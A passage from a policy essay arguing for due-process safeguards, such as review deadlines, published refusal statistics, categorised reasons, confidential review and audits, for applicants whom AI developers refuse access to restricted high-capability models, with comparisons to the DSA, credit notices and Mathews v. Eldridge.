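Anthropic aims to answer applicants within seven business days, with a decision or a request for more information. That is quick, but the target covers only first decisions and doesn't limit how long reviews can take. The DSA gives outside bodies up to 90 days in most cases, which is long enough for a newer model to replace the one an applicant wanted. A 30-day limit, as in lending, would be more useful. If the company missed the deadline, the case could go straight to the outside reviewer. Automatic approval would be too dangerous at the highest tiers.

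The last safeguard is for companies to publish the number of approvals, refusals, withdrawals, appeals and reversals, broken down by tier and type of applicant. The DSA requires online services to publish data on their moderation decisions at least once a year, and the largest platforms at least twice (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

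Appeal figures alone would not show how often a developer wrongly refuses applicants. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 appeal, and 20 win. It has reversed 40% of the refusals that were appealed and 2% of all refusals. The true error rate could be well above 2%, because many people don't bother to appeal or don't know they can. A low reversal rate might mean that the first decisions were good or that the reviewers rarely questioned them.

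### Why these rules don't cover refused access

Nothing stops OpenAI from adopting all these safeguards voluntarily, but none of the existing systems requires it to.

| System | Whom it protects | Why it doesn't cover a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Users whose posts or accounts a company restricts | The articles cover restrictions based on information that users provide to the service, not a refusal to supply a model |
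| US credit notices | People and businesses seeking loans | Access to a model isn't credit |
| Oversight Board | Users of Meta's services | Other companies have no duty to follow it |

The recruiter's case is closer to those the DSA covers, because OpenAI closed an existing account over material the recruiter had entered. But Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms that spread users' information to the public, which ChatGPT doesn't do with a private conversation.

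The US Constitution's guarantee of due process doesn't protect refused applicants either, because it binds governments and not companies. But the test courts use to decide how much procedure due process requires, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), could guide a developer. A court considers how much the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce mistakes, and how much of a burden the safeguard would be. For Daybreak Blue, with thousands of applicants, this suggests giving those refused a brief reason and a review on request. A water company that loses GPT-6 Cyber in the middle of repairs has more at stake, so it should normally get a warning and a chance to respond before its access ends, unless OpenAI suspects an attack.

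### Do reasons help attackers?

The main objection to giving reasons is that attackers would learn from them. A forger who is told that his fake company was registered too recently could buy an older company and try again. If each refusal revealed one weakness, he could fix five weaknesses in five more attempts. At Anthropic, where refused applicants can reapply after seven days, that would take about five weeks.

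But a reason helps an honest applicant more than a forger when it names a requirement that is hard to fake. If OpenAI tells the researcher that it wants a reference from a maintainer whose software she has helped to repair, she can get one in an afternoon. The forger would have to deceive the maintainer or do the repairs. Reasons that reveal how a check works, such as which feature of a passport looked wrong, are more dangerous.

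A developer could therefore give reasons by category, much as lenders can already cite "length of employment" without explaining how it counted against the applicant.

| Reason for refusal | What to tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| She doesn't meet a published requirement, such as a minimum age | The requirement |
| She hasn't shown enough security experience | What evidence would be enough |
| Her identity document failed a check | That the check failed, but not which feature caused it |
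| The developer suspects her of planning an attack | A standard reply and a way to request confidential review |

The standard reply serves the same purpose as the ban on banks telling customers about suspicious activity reports. European lawmakers also exempted deceptive commercial content posted in bulk from Article 17, so platforms don't have to explain to spammers how they were caught.

Confidential review would protect applicants in the last row. Like Britain's special advocates, the reviewer would have a security clearance and see the secret evidence, but he would decide the case himself and tell the applicant only whether the refusal stands. He could also ask her neutral questions, such as where she worked in 2023, to check whether the developer had confused her with someone else, though this would not catch every mistake. Attackers could appeal too, but they would learn little from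 a one-word reply, and the developer could limit repeated baseless appeals.

Auditing a random sample of refusals would catch some of the mistakes that applicants never challenge. If an auditor reexamined 200 of 2,000 refusals and found 20 wrong, a developer such as OpenAI would know that probably between 6% and 14% of all 2,000 were wrong. Attackers would learn nothing about particular checks from that figure, but it would help applicants only if the developer acted on it. If most of the mistakes involved researchers without employers, the developer should correct its criteria and invite every researcher it had refused for lacking an employer to reapply, including those who never complained.
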